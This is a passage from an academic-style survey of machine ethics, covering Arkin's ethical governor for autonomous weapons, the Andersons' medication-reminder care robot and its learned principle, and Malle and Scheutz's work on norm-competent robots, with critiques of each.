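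These tests show that the software can apply formal rules to a correct description of a scene, but not that a robot could produce that description. Arkin's team assumed that robots would eventually be able to tell combatants from civilians and estimate their own uncertainty, even in the confusion of battle. The weapon statistics and the table of acceptable damage were hypothetical. The team never tested the governor with real weapons or in real combat, and never compared its decisions with those of soldiers in the same situations.

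The assumption about perception matters most for the laws of war. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are not lawful targets. The governor's algorithm changes such a soldier's status to non-combatant and calls on friendly forces to take the soldier prisoner. This step helps only if the robot can recognise surrender, and people do not always surrender in the same way.

### Why Arkin expects robots to do better than soldiers

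Arkin claims that robots might eventually behave better than human soldiers, not that they would fight without mistakes. He gives some of his reasons in the article *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure what it has seen, and a commander can sacrifice it to avoid endangering civilians. Robots will also have sensors better suited to the battlefield than human eyes and ears. In his 2009 book on governing lethal robots, Arkin adds that fear and hysteria push soldiers towards crimes, and that machines need not suffer from either.

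These are good reasons for taking frightened people out of danger but weaker ones for letting a machine choose its targets, because a remotely controlled robot has most of the same advantages. Its operator is in no physical danger and can use its sensors. Removing the operator may help when the enemy jams the radio link or when a person would react too slowly. But those are military advantages, and Arkin needs a further argument that they also protect civilians.

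Military robots may do little harm to civilians in some places, such as stretches of open sea with no merchant shipping. *Robots and Respect* argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, although it still finds something ethically wrong with such targeting. The demonstration with the hospital and the taxi concerns a much harder setting.

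### Obedience without an alternative

Dumouchel and Damiano criticise ethical military robots in the last chapter of their book *Living with Robots*. Their criticism concerns what happens when engineers treat morality as a set of limits on a machine. It does not depend on anyone having a social relationship with these robots, which are very unlike the companions in the rest of the book.

One objection is that an autonomous system is not fully ethical if it is forced to follow its rules. Bianchini and Datteri (2020) call this an apparent paradox in *Paul Dumouchel e Luisa Damiano, Vivere con i robot*, their review of the book's Italian edition. They also think Dumouchel and Damiano explain too little about how their account of coordination between people and robots would improve robot ethics.

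*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a later article (Dumouchel, 2021), makes the reasoning clearer. It separates human autonomy from technical autonomy, much as Funk and Coeckelbergh do. Nobody defines a living being's autonomy in advance, but a machine's maker decides what it should do by itself, and anything else it does is a malfunction. People who say that robots would be morally better than soldiers mean that robots would always follow "the code of ethics that we inputted in them". On this account, a drone that spares a hospital is carrying out the choice of the people who wrote the rule.

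The objection can be set out in three steps.

1. An agent acts morally only if it could have broken the rule.
2. A robot with a working governor cannot break the rule.
3. So the robot does not act morally, even when it does what morality requires.

Premise 1 is controversial. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a person who decides to do something for his own reasons, unaware that someone stands ready to force him to do it if he wavers. The person could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, because nobody had to interfere. The governor resembles the person standing by in Frankfurt's example, since it intervenes only when the robot's controller generates a forbidden attack. So the lack of an alternative cannot fully explain why the robot is not a moral agent.

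A better explanation is that nothing in the robot cares about the patients in the hospital. In the simulation, the controller generates attacks on every enemy it identifies, and the governor blocks some of them. A soldier who holds fire for the patients' sake acts morally even if a superior would have stopped the attack anyway. This version of the objection keeps Dumouchel's point about whose choice the robot carries out, without requiring that moral agents always be free to do wrong. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, goes further, arguing that the whole project of building ethics into machines rests on a mistaken idea of what ethics is.

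### Who can override the robot

Baron's review of *Living with Robots*, by Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano, summarises the political part of the book's critique, which is about who decides when the rules apply. A robot that automatically obeyed the Geneva Conventions would be reassuring, but the military would want the power to override that limit in exceptional circumstances. That power would belong to a few senior officers.

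In Arkin's design, each rule has a marker that shows whether it is active, and operators can override a rule by using its marker to switch it off. Changing the rules taken from the laws of war requires permission from two people, which protects against one reckless operator but not against a decision by the command. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) discusses what such overrides would mean and describes a prototype "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission.

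A general who orders a hundred soldiers to fire on a crowd has to reckon with the possibility that any of them may refuse. A robot army would lack this safeguard. A hundred robots fitted with the governor would all hold fire while the prohibition was active, but all would fire once the people with the authority to switch it off had done so. The governor may prevent many crimes by individual soldiers while making a crime ordered from above easier to carry out.

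Dumouchel's 2021 article describes a similar shift in past wars. Global communications and remote weapons let senior leaders act on the battlefield without relying on subordinates, who might disobey. When a US drone killed a terrorist commander in Pakistan, the US government readily claimed responsibility. Nobody could put the drone on trial, and the people who had authorised the strike were too senior for another country to prosecute. Dumouchel concludes that these weapons create an "accountability gap", in which people admit responsibility but never have to answer for it. Fewer people are responsible for an attack, even though more help to carry it out, including analysts, sensor operators and maintenance staff.

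Most of this evidence comes from drones whose crews fired by remote control. Dumouchel accepts this but thinks full autonomy would change little, because the concentration of power comes from the whole system of communications and command. That weakens the argument against the governor in particular. A governor that recorded every override, and who had ordered it, might even make senior officers easier to hold to account. But the military would control the records, so outsiders would benefit only if a court or parliament could demand them.

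Andreas Matthias, the philosopher who named the responsibility gap, thinks most cases of harm by learning robots fall into it. The governor's rules leave less of a gap than this suggests, because people write them in advance and the software reports which one blocked an attack. The robot's perception is more of a problem. If software trained on examples mistakes a wedding for a gathering of fighters, the governor may apply every rule correctly to a false description. Arkin's design requires someone to accept responsibility before the mission, but that person may have had no way to foresee the mistake. Dumouchel rejects the idea that nobody is responsible in such cases. He thinks it confuses what caused an event with who is morally and legally responsible for it, and that people should look for responsibility only among humans.

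### Whether compliance is enough

Arkin can reply that he never set out to build a moral agent. In a United Nations paper, he uses "autonomy" only in the engineer's sense, to mean that people delegate decisions to a machine they have programmed. In an interview with Robohub, he defines an ethical robot as one that can comply with human norms. A governor has to prevent unlawful killing, and the patients in the hospital are spared whether or not the drone is concerned for them.

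This reply largely answers the objection about obedience. The constraint view already holds that robots are not answerable for what they do, so its defenders can agree with Dumouchel that the robot's choices belong to other people. The rest of the objection is that the words "ethical" and "moral" may lead the public to credit a weapon with a conscience. In *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*, Dumouchel (2019) attacks what he calls the myth of moral machines. An army could avoid this problem by calling the device a compliance filter.

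The reply does not answer the political objection, which gets stronger as compliance improves. If a robot always follows its active rules, whoever can change those rules fully controls it. Arkin also needs limits on those people, which the governor cannot provide. A legislature could forbid all overrides of the laws of war, so that officers could switch off only the rules of engagement. This would remove much of the danger that Dumouchel and Damiano identify, provided that officers could not evade the ban by changing the software.

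Compliance with the rules also doesn't cover cases in which firing would be lawful but a decent person would hold back. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell saw him as a fellow creature. A robot required to engage enemy soldiers would have fired unless its rules made an exception for such a case. Arkin could reply that soldiers also commit murders that a robot would not, and that preventing those matters more. If so, a governed robot might still reduce wrongful deaths, but it may not keep everything of moral value in a soldier's judgement.

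Baron's summary of the book suggests instead giving military robots some leeway and enough artificial empathy to deter them from atrocities. This seems more dangerous than the governor. Bellaby (2021) argues that an AI capable of real critical reflection would be unpredictable and therefore dangerous in a weapon. A robot free to refuse an unlawful order might also refuse a lawful order to stop firing. Artificial empathy might reduce the risk, but nobody has shown that it would restrain a robot in combat. Arkin's own proposal includes affective functions, though he uses them to adjust a rule-following robot rather than to replace the rules. For weapons, at least, Dumouchel and Damiano's criticism of who controls the rules is more convincing than the case for loosening the rules.

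### Autonomous weapons in 2026

No armed force has publicly reported using a governor like Arkin's in combat. Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves have been in service for years. Dumouchel's examples include the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, where a person can usually veto a launch. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can follow a target to impact after losing contact with the operator. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically governing autonomous weapons is in force, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

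Researchers still discuss how to build ethics into such weapons. *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) includes a chapter by Elke Schwarz on the problems of algorithmic ethics for lethal systems, and one by Jens Hälterlein on plans for "responsible" AI in a European combat aircraft project. Existing weapons mostly rely on cruder limits, such as a restricted range or a single type of target. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches for enemy radar transmitters. This limit needs no moral reasoning and is much easier to test than a governor, but it does not protect a hospital next to a radar.

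## A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine

Arkin's governor can only block or adjust attacks that another program proposes. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, wanted a robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions, because behaving well also involves helping people. Their test case is a robot that reminds elderly people to take their medicine. When someone refuses a dose, the robot can remind them again later, accept the refusal, or tell a doctor or nurse. The robot is meant to be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's classification.

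### How the program learns a principle

Anderson and Anderson start from W. D. Ross's 1930 theory of prima facie duties. A prima facie duty binds a person unless a stronger duty overrides it, as when someone breaks a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. Ross relied on intuition to tell which duty was stronger in a given case. Intuition is no help to a machine, so in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* they describe using machine learning to determine which duty is stronger.

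The Andersons began with a dilemma doctors face when a competent adult refuses a treatment. The doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. In choosing, the doctor has three duties to consider: preventing harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy, or right to decide. The Andersons scored each action on each duty with a whole number, from −2 for a strong violation to +2 for strong satisfaction.

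In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, knowing that mild complications may follow. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for preventing harm and −1 for doing good. Trying again to persuade the patient scores −1, +1 and +1. The Andersons took the right answers for such cases from the ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and in this one the doctor should accept the refusal.

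This scoring allows 18 cases. The Andersons gave the program the answers to four, and it found a principle that also produced the answers they considered correct for the other 14. According to this principle, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to do good. The Andersons believe nobody had stated this principle before, although ethicists' judgements already implied it.

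The learning technique, inductive logic programming, searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain how their later program, GenEth, applies it in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*.

1. An ethicist scores two possible actions and tells the program which is better.
2. The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's scores to make a positive example. Subtracting the other way round makes a negative example.
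3. The program starts with a rule so general that it ranks every action above every other.
4. It adds conditions until the rule fits all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

Sometimes an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must either name another feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider range of scores.

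### One refused dose

For the medication robot, scores run from −1 to +1 for preventing harm, −2 to +2 for doing good, and −1 to +1 for respecting autonomy. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the rule that GenEth found. Let H, B and A be the first action's scores for harm, benefit and autonomy minus the second action's. The first action is preferable if

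H ≥ 1, or B ≥ 3, or (H ≥ −1 and B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1).

An action is therefore preferable if it prevents more harm or does much more good. It can also be preferable because it respects autonomy, as long as it does not do too badly on the other two duties.

Suppose a resident of a care home refuses her noon dose. The table compares three versions of the case, with made-up scores for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order.

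| What the dose would do | Notify the nurse | Accept the refusal | Notify minus accept | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make her slightly more comfortable | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, 2, −2 | Accept |
| Give her considerable relief | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | 0, 4, −2 | Notify |
| Prevent some harm and make her slightly more comfortable | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | 2, 2, −2 | Notify |

In the first version, notifying the nurse fails all three conditions, since 0 is less than 1, 2 is less than 3, and −2 is less than −1. Comparing accepting the refusal with notifying the nurse gives 0, −2 and 2, which meets the third condition, so the robot accepts the refusal. In the second version, the benefit difference is 4, which is enough for the robot to notify the nurse. In the third, the harm difference alone is enough.

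The decision reverses as the benefit difference rises from 2 to 4. At 3, the rule ranks each action above the other, so they tie, and the Andersons let the robot choose either one. A harm difference of 1 also produces a tie when the benefit difference is 2, as in the first and third versions. With any larger harm difference, the robot notifies the nurse.

The robot relies on a doctor to judge the medical stakes. The doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The doctor also enters the greatest good the dose could do and how many hours it would take to lose that good. The robot adjusts the scores as time passes. If missing the noon dose would cause harm by four o'clock, the robot might accept a refusal at noon, remind the resident again during the afternoon and notify the nurse by four.

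The Andersons programmed an early version of this system into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could walk up to a patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and e-mail a supervisor. As far as the Andersons knew, it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

In a later version, described in slides by Anderson and Anderson (2017), the robot chooses among six actions, including charging its battery and looking for tasks, by scoring each on seven duties. When a reminder is due in their example, reminding scores +1 for honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, so the robot gives the reminder. For respecting autonomy, notifying a supervisor scores −2 and warning the patient scores −1. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) tried the approach on a simulated robot and a real one.

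### Why the learned rule is still predetermined

In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons explain that the program learns its rule while they design the software. They then encode the finished rule in the robot before it meets any patient. By then, people have chosen the duties, the range of scores and the verdicts on the example cases. A resident's refusal can change what the robot does next but not how much weight it gives to refusals. In this sense the norms are predetermined, even though nobody wrote the final rule by hand. A robot that learned social norms from the behaviour of the people around it would differ in this respect.

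The range of scores can matter as much as the verdicts. The doctor in the antibiotic case should accept the refusal, partly because a fully autonomous decision scores +2. The medication robot's autonomy scale stops at +1, so a refusal based on lifelong beliefs gets the same score as a refusal by someone busy watching television. If the religious patient lived in the care home, her case would match the third version in the table, and the robot would notify the nurse.

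The Andersons could reply that notifying a nurse is milder than pressing the patient to change her mind, because the nurse can still accept the refusal. This is a fair defence of the first report, but a weaker one by the tenth, when the patient has already explained herself and the robot is still e-mailing the nurse.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to scoring autonomy as one quantity among others. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to benefit ten thousand shareholders. To protect her, a scoring system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at about −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough with only one shareholder. Hooker and Kim see no reason why her autonomy should be worth more when more people stand to gain from violating it. The problem does not arise with one resident and one medicine, but it could in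 a home where one robot serves forty people.

Hooker and Kim's alternative derives rules from what an agent can consistently will everyone to do. On their account, interfering with someone's action does not violate their autonomy if they gave informed consent to the interference. This suggests asking care home residents, when they move in, which missed medicines the robot may report. A resident might agree to reports of missed heart tablets but not missed sleeping pills. The robot would still follow rules fixed in advance, with the resident's help in setting them.

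### How much people agree

The Andersons' method depends on agreement about cases. They tested for this agreement by asking five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the system in 123 of 140 responses (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. They disagreed most about refused treatment, which the Andersons consider the least suitable of the four areas for an autonomous machine.

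The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. About 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the system. Above all, the Andersons chose and described the dilemmas, so the test could not show whether residents would have raised different ones.

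In *Can We Agree on What Robots Should be Allowed to Do?* (2020), Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems surveyed potential users about a hypothetical care robot whose patient does not comply with treatment. They asked how acceptable users found various responses by the robot, including some that might violate the patient's autonomy or privacy, and looked for the ones people agreed on. They concluded that a survey is a promising and inexpensive way to select rules for such a robot.

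A survey has some advantages over a panel of ethicists. It consults the people who might have to live with the robot, and anyone can check how the answers led to the rules. Hooker and Kim also doubt that ethicists' intuitions are better than other people's, though they admit that the research they cite mostly compares ethicists' behaviour with their stated beliefs. But people who answer questions about an imaginary robot have not lived with one for six months. A majority's approval also does little for a resident who minds being reported, whom respect for autonomy is supposed to protect.

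### Should anyone build moral machines?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think that machine ethicists have not justified building artificial moral agents, and that companies should not keep developing them for sale until machine ethicists do. They examine six reasons machine ethicists have given for building these machines: they are inevitable, would prevent harm, are necessary for public trust, would prevent immoral use, would reason better than people about morality, and would help people understand it.

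On inevitability, van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish a machine in a morally charged situation from one that people have given a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and warns the call taker of a possible heart attack. A life may depend on Corti, but a human makes the decision. They also mention therapy dogs, which do valuable work in care homes without ethical reasoning.

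*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight researchers. They agree that research on these machines is worthwhile, but for different reasons. Alan Winfield wants to know whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all, and he is sceptical about using such machines in the real world. This is compatible with much of the critique, since van Wynsberghe and Robbins mainly oppose commercial products.

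Adam Poulsen cites the shortage of carers in arguing that care robots should reason ethically, so that they can adapt to each patient's values. He would limit this to certain situations chosen in advance, and he thinks surgical robots should not reason ethically at all. He says a therapy dog would be better at its job if it understood its patient's values. The shortage of carers is a good reason to automate some reminders, but somebody must still be available to receive the robot's reports when patients refuse their medicine.

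Ben Byford points out that in some fields, such as driving, people react too slowly to take over from a machine. This argument does not apply much to the medication robot, because there is usually enough time to ask a nurse when a patient refuses a tablet.

Fabio Fossa's more useful reply is that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, automating the task gives the machine a moral role, whether or not anyone intended this. A nurse uses moral judgement to decide whether a missed dose matters enough to override a patient's wishes. A simple pill dispenser that sends an alert after every missed dose does no ethical reasoning, but its makers have decided that preventing harm always outweighs the patient's wishes.

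The doctor who enters the harm, benefit and hours for each medicine could instead enter a deadline, such as "tell the nurse if she has not taken it by four", so that the machine would not have to do the reasoning. For a single medicine, the Andersons' rule has much the same effect. Their principle is more useful when a robot has to compare many tasks, as the later Nao robot did, or explain why it put one before another. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore have the better case about a simple reminder device, but the Andersons have a reasonable answer for a robot that looks after a whole ward.

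In their reply, the Andersons say they do not want machines to make every ethical decision and would keep humans involved where there is no agreement on the ethics. They say the need for machine ethics is inevitable, because developers are already building autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. They also deny that their robot would be a moral agent in the human sense. They see this as an advantage, because they do not want machines to be able to act unethically and, in line with the constraint view, want people to blame the designers and builders when something goes wrong.

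### When ethicists have not agreed

The Andersons hold that machines "should not be making decisions where there is no consensus" among ethicists about what is right. They accept that this would keep machines out of some work people would like them to do, but they expect the loss to be small because they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat one another.

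Tolmeijer and colleagues object that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, and Hooker and Kim make the same point. Suppose ethicists are divided over whether the medication robot should report a certain kind of refusal. The robot can't avoid the decision by handing it to a human, because that means telling the nurse, which is one of the two disputed actions. The other is staying silent.

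The Andersons can avoid this problem by applying the rule earlier, when a care home decides whether to use the robot for this task. If ethicists disagree about too many refusals, the home should not use it. As Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, people then lose whatever good the robot would have done, and a ban does nothing to start the conversation that might produce agreement.

Supporters of the participation view object that relations with social robots raise new questions on which there is no consensus yet. The Andersons' rule partly addresses this objection, because it would stop a robot from imposing an answer to a question that people know is open. It works less well when nobody has noticed that the question is new.

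Suppose a lonely resident starts refusing her noon dose because each refusal brings the robot back for another chat. The robot scores this as an ordinary refusal and counts further reminders as pressure on her autonomy, although she wants them. Ethicists agree about ordinary refusals, so the consensus rule doesn't flag the case. But the home now has to decide whether the robot should keep visiting, visit without mentioning the medicine, or tell someone that she is lonely, a choice the ethicists who scored the original cases had no reason to consider.

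Once somebody made the discovery, an ethicist could add loneliness to GenEth as a feature and supply new verdicts. The later Nao robot already has a duty to reduce the time a patient spends without interaction. But the discovery would have to come from residents and staff, who have no formal part in a method that relies on agreement among ethicists.

Care ethics, which judges conduct by how well it responds to a particular person's needs, gives residents a larger role. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, draw on Joan Tronto, who treats the response of the person receiving care as part of the care itself. A carer who ignores that response cannot tell whether the care was good. Pirni and colleagues still want some principles, and they propose autonomy and vulnerability as two that guide care without dictating what to do in each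 case.

A supervised trial could combine this with the Andersons' rule. For the first few months, the robot would only recommend whether to report a refusal, and a staff member on site would decide after talking to the resident. The robot would not act on disputed questions, and the home would learn which questions its residents raise. Such a trial is compatible with the Andersons' approach because they are willing to keep humans involved. It would be harder to run in a private home with no staff, which is where the robot is most wanted.

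### Care robots with adjustable values

Another response to disagreement is to let the robot's values vary. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) simulates a care robot facing the Andersons' dilemma. The resident postpones a reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken the medicine. The robot can report this to a care worker elsewhere, record it in a log that the care worker reviews several times a week, or remind her again.

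The robot starts with two fixed rules. It must not disobey the resident, and it must report a dose that she acknowledged but did not take. Three settings make up what Ramanayake and Nallur call its character: how much it values her autonomy, how much it values her wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept. The robot may bend a rule if the action fits these settings and a database of expert opinions supports it. An elder-care practitioner with more than ten years' experience supplied the opinions. With a high setting for autonomy, the robot can more easily log the missed dose instead of reporting it.

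This design lets two care homes use the same robot with different values, which the Andersons' single principle does not. The norms are still predetermined, since the designers chose which settings exist and one practitioner's opinions limit what those settings can do. It also matters who adjusts the settings, since a care home short of staff might turn up the one for autonomy to receive fewer reports.

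Residents could choose the settings instead. *Machine Ethics in Care* examines a stronger version of this idea, in which a care robot acts as its user's "moral avatar" to increase the user's autonomy. This is hard to apply when someone asks the robot never to report a refused dose and later becomes confused. The robot would then have to follow either the earlier instruction or somebody else's view of what the person needs now.

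Recent work suggests that settings for autonomy and wellbeing would leave out a lot. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 papers on social robots in healthcare, education and the home, then consulted two groups of experts in the ethics of technology. They distinguish the values that people bring to a robot's design from those that emerge as people interact with it over time. Under autonomy, their initial list includes both independence and the risk that users become emotionally or physically dependent on the robot. A robot that respected every refusal could still make patients dependent on it. The reviewed papers came from authors in North America and Western Europe, so people elsewhere might add other concerns.

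Robots that hold conversations widen the gap. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) discusses ElliQ, a companion robot that uses large language models to talk with socially isolated people who live alone. The resident in Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation can only acknowledge or postpone a reminder. Someone talking to a robot like ElliQ can explain, joke or change the subject, and the robot can try to persuade them. A setting for whether the robot reports a refusal would not settle how hard it may press them to take the medicine, and a person with no other company that day may find it difficult to say no.

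## Robots that follow social norms

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, who studies human-robot interaction at Tufts University, want robots to learn how to behave from the communities they enter. The Andersons' robot, by contrast, gets its principle from ethicists before it is used with patients. Much of what Malle and Scheutz have in mind is everyday behavior, such as waiting in line or keeping quiet in a library, with lower stakes than a patient refusing medicine. People already held these norms before robots arrived, so the project belongs on the constraint side. But the designers do not write all the rules in advance, which brings the project closer to the participation view than Arkin's governor or the Andersons' robot.

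### What norm competence means

*Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) proposes that a robot collaborator must be able to learn, represent, activate and apply social and moral norms. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) calls this ability norm competence. It defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough people in a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Queueing for coffee is a norm by this definition, while putting milk in it is only a widespread preference because nobody demands that others do it.

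Norms are narrower than values such as fairness or dignity, which apply across many contexts. When the researchers asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named were specific to the scene. Scheutz prefers to call the engineers' problem "norm alignment" rather than "value alignment", according to Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024).

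Malle and colleagues represent a norm as a relation between an action A and a context C, with a number for its strength:

D(A, C) = s, where 0 ≤ s ≤ 1

A strength of 0 means the community forbids the action in that context, 0.5 means the action is optional, and 1 means the community requires it. A range around the number shows how consistently people follow the norm.

For a household robot, vacuuming the living room might have a norm strength of 0.5 when nobody is there, 0.1 when someone is asleep on the sofa, and 0.7 when guests are due in half an hour. If guests are due while the grandfather is asleep on the sofa, two norms conflict. If the robot measures the severity of a violation by the distance from 0.5, waking him scores 0.4 and leaving the carpet dirty scores 0.2, so it doesn't vacuum. The numbers are invented, but Malle and colleagues do want robots to resolve conflicts between norms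 by keeping the total severity of violations low.

### Learning from the household

People learn norms from explicit instruction, observation, the consequences of their own actions, and others' approval and disapproval, but all of these leave gaps for a robot. Someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing visible, so a robot could watch a family for years without discovering that nobody may read the daughter's diary. People also rarely praise each other for following ordinary norms, such as waiting in line. Trial and error would reveal more, but the family would have to put up with the robot's mistakes. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, which it then updates by watching, taking instruction and asking for advice.

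In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank Robotics, asks its human partner in each new context which of its actions are obligatory, forbidden or permitted. It stores the answers as norms, each with a measure of uncertainty.

When a robot asks a household about its norms, the people may often form a new norm in answering rather than report one they already hold. Most families have no view on whether a robot may enter a bedroom at night until the robot asks, and then someone has to decide. This is roughly how the participation view expects norms for living with robots to arise. The norm may also depend on whom the robot asks, since a teenager and a grandparent may give different answers.

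### Seven troubles with norm-compliant robots

The strength of a norm measures how much people demand an action, not whether they are right to demand it. *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots* (Coggins, 2024) describes seven problems that result from this, in a chapter co-written with the philosopher Steffen Steinert.

| Trouble | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm biases | The people who choose the norms mistake their own group's customs for everyone's | A receptionist robot asks visitors to uncover their faces, including a Muslim woman who wears a veil |
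| Paternalism | A few people decide what is good for users, and the robot holds users to it | A robot ignores any command that contains a swear word |
| Tyranny of the majority | Users vote on the norms and the losing side has to live with the result | 51% want the robot to follow a norm and 49% do not |
| Pluralistic ignorance | People uphold a norm they privately dislike because they think everyone else supports it | A robot on a campus learns that students approve of binge drinking, when many only join in to avoid seeming odd |
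| Paths of least resistance | People go on following a norm they have rejected because changing takes effort | Staff who believe in equality still recommend a male voice for robots that give orders |
| Outdated norms | A community drops a norm without warning and the robot keeps it | A robot goes on offering handshakes at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Robot-induced norm change | People adapt their own norms to what the robot can and cannot do | Patients learn never to ask a nurse-like robot for more painkillers, and come to accept care from machines |

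A better choice of norms would address some of these problems. Norm biases and paths of least resistance both give the robot a parochial or unfair norm, which a more varied group of advisers might have kept out. The tyranny of the majority is partly the same problem, since majorities can support unfair norms, as white majorities in the United States once supported racial segregation. But a 51 to 49 vote would cause trouble even if both options were harmless, because a single robot in a shared hallway has to behave one way or the other.

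The remaining four count against compliance itself, because following the norm, or holding people to it, causes the harm. Not swearing may be a good habit, but a robot that makes people practise it takes the decision away from them. The fault here lies in enforcement, since a robot that merely avoided swearing would not be paternalistic. In a case of pluralistic ignorance, every robot that follows the unpopular norm looks like another supporter, which gives people who dislike the norm another reason to keep quiet.

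It is hard to judge when a robot should abandon an outdated norm. The first executives who wore casual clothes to work were breaking a dress code, and it became clear only later that they were helping to end it. A robot that updates its norms slowly will reinforce the old code, but if it updates them quickly, it will copy people who are simply being rude. Some engineers train machines on children's stories to teach them normal behaviour, and Coggins and Steinert point out that even stories written ten years ago may teach parenting norms that are now out of fashion.

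Robot-induced norm change is the hardest of these troubles to fix by choosing the right norms, because it could happen with a robot whose bedside manner was perfect. Good manners might even speed up the change by making the robot easier to accept in place of a nurse. But patients would also have to adapt to a robot with bad manners, and would probably be worse off. This trouble therefore shows only that complying with norms is not enough. Coggins and Steinert do not reject compliance, and they call the attempt to build norm-compliant robots worthwhile.

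### Why a robot's norm can feel personal

All seven troubles could also affect software without a body. Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, argues that the troubles are different with a robot, because people experience its actions as coming from someone. The same norm may feel like bureaucratic exclusion when written into software, but like personal correction, pressure or even coercion when a robot enacts it. A robot can stand in someone's way, come close and touch them, which makes refusing harder and makes it less clear whether they have consented.

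If the veiled visitor had come across the rule about uncovered faces on an online booking form, she could have closed the page, complained or phoned. To refuse in the lobby, she has to walk around a robot as tall as a child, which is facing her and repeating its request while other people wait behind her.

Küçükuncular's article is an opinion piece and reports no experiment that delivers the same norm in both ways. The claim is plausible given the experiments that Moon and colleagues review, in which people conformed to robots' answers and matched the rhythm of a robot arm. If the claim is right, designers have a reason to separate following a norm from enforcing it. The receptionist robot could speak quietly and leave requests about clothing to staff, who can tell when to drop the matter.

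A robot can exert this kind of pressure even when it corrects nobody. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz imagine a robot playing a clapping game with a child in the living room. The child makes a mistake and pushes the robot, and a parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot detects the child's distress, shows a game on its chest screen and invites the child to sit in its warm lap. It follows a decent norm about comforting upset children, but undercuts the parent by doing so. Arnold and Scheutz call the question of what a robot should do "not a technical puzzle but an ongoing, adaptive project". Here one of the chief advocates of norm competence concedes a good deal to the participation view.

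### Can a robot's question weaken a norm?

There is little evidence that machines change the norms people apply to each other. Coggins and Steinert cite a 2019 YouGov survey in which more than half of virtual assistant users said they were rude to their assistants, but this does not show that they became ruder to people. Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams, computer scientists at the Colorado School of Mines, have tested a narrower effect under controlled conditions.

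One line of research starts from a flaw in how robots handle ambiguous orders. If someone asks for "the cup" and there are two, the robot asks which one. Robot software usually generates this question as soon as it detects the ambiguity, before checking whether the order is acceptable. A robot told to punch Sean may therefore ask which Sean, implying that it is willing to punch him, although it would never punch anybody.

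Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?*, gave 60 Americans recruited online a written scenario about a robot and two important laboratory computers. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of the computers. They then imagined ordering the robot either to inspect "the computer" or to destroy it. After either order, the robot asked whether they meant the left one or the right one. Participants then rated permissibility again. Those who imagined the order to destroy raised their ratings more than those who imagined the order to inspect.

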